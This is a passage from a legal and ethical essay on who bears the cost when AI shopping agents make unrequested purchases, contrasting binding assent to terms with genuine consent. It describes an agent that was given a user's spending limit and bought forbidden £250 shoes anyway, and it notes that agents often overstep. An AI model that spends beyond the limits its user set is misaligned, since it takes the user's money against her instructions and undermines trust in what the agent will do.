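As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have decided whether a consumer must pay for an agent's unrequested purchase under terms like these. Barry reports that courts had not yet tested AI companies' terms for business customers either. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that in March, in one of the best-known lawsuits over shopping agents, a court temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet browser from buying on Amazon for its users. Amazon had objected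 to the agent's access to its site, and the order did not address who pays for an agent's mistakes. Disputes over small losses may also rarely lead to published rulings. OpenAI's American terms require arbitration for most disputes unless users opt out within 30 days, though users can take individual claims to small claims court.

### Assent that binds and consent that justifies

If an American and a French consumer clicked the same button with equally little idea of what an agent might do, OpenAI's cap would apply to the American but not to the French consumer. The difference comes from the law where they live, so whether a term binds someone is poor evidence of what she understood. The *Berman* test doesn't measure understanding either, since a user can meet it without learning that the terms mention agents.

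Consent can also be genuine when a term is unenforceable. A French lawyer might study a clause on purchases the agent makes without being asked, understand how often the agent oversteps, and accept the risk for convenience. A court could still find the clause unfair if it is a standard term that she could not negotiate. Carol, the would-be kidney donor in Faden and Beauchamp's example, was in a similar position.

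The law can have good reasons to bind people who did not consent in this fuller sense. A shop that sent the £250 shoes in good faith did nothing wrong, and it may be fairer for the user to pay than for the shop to lose the sale. The agent failed them both, so this argument holds even though she had forbidden the purchase. It is much weaker when the developer makes it, because the developer's agent had been given her limit and spent the money anyway.
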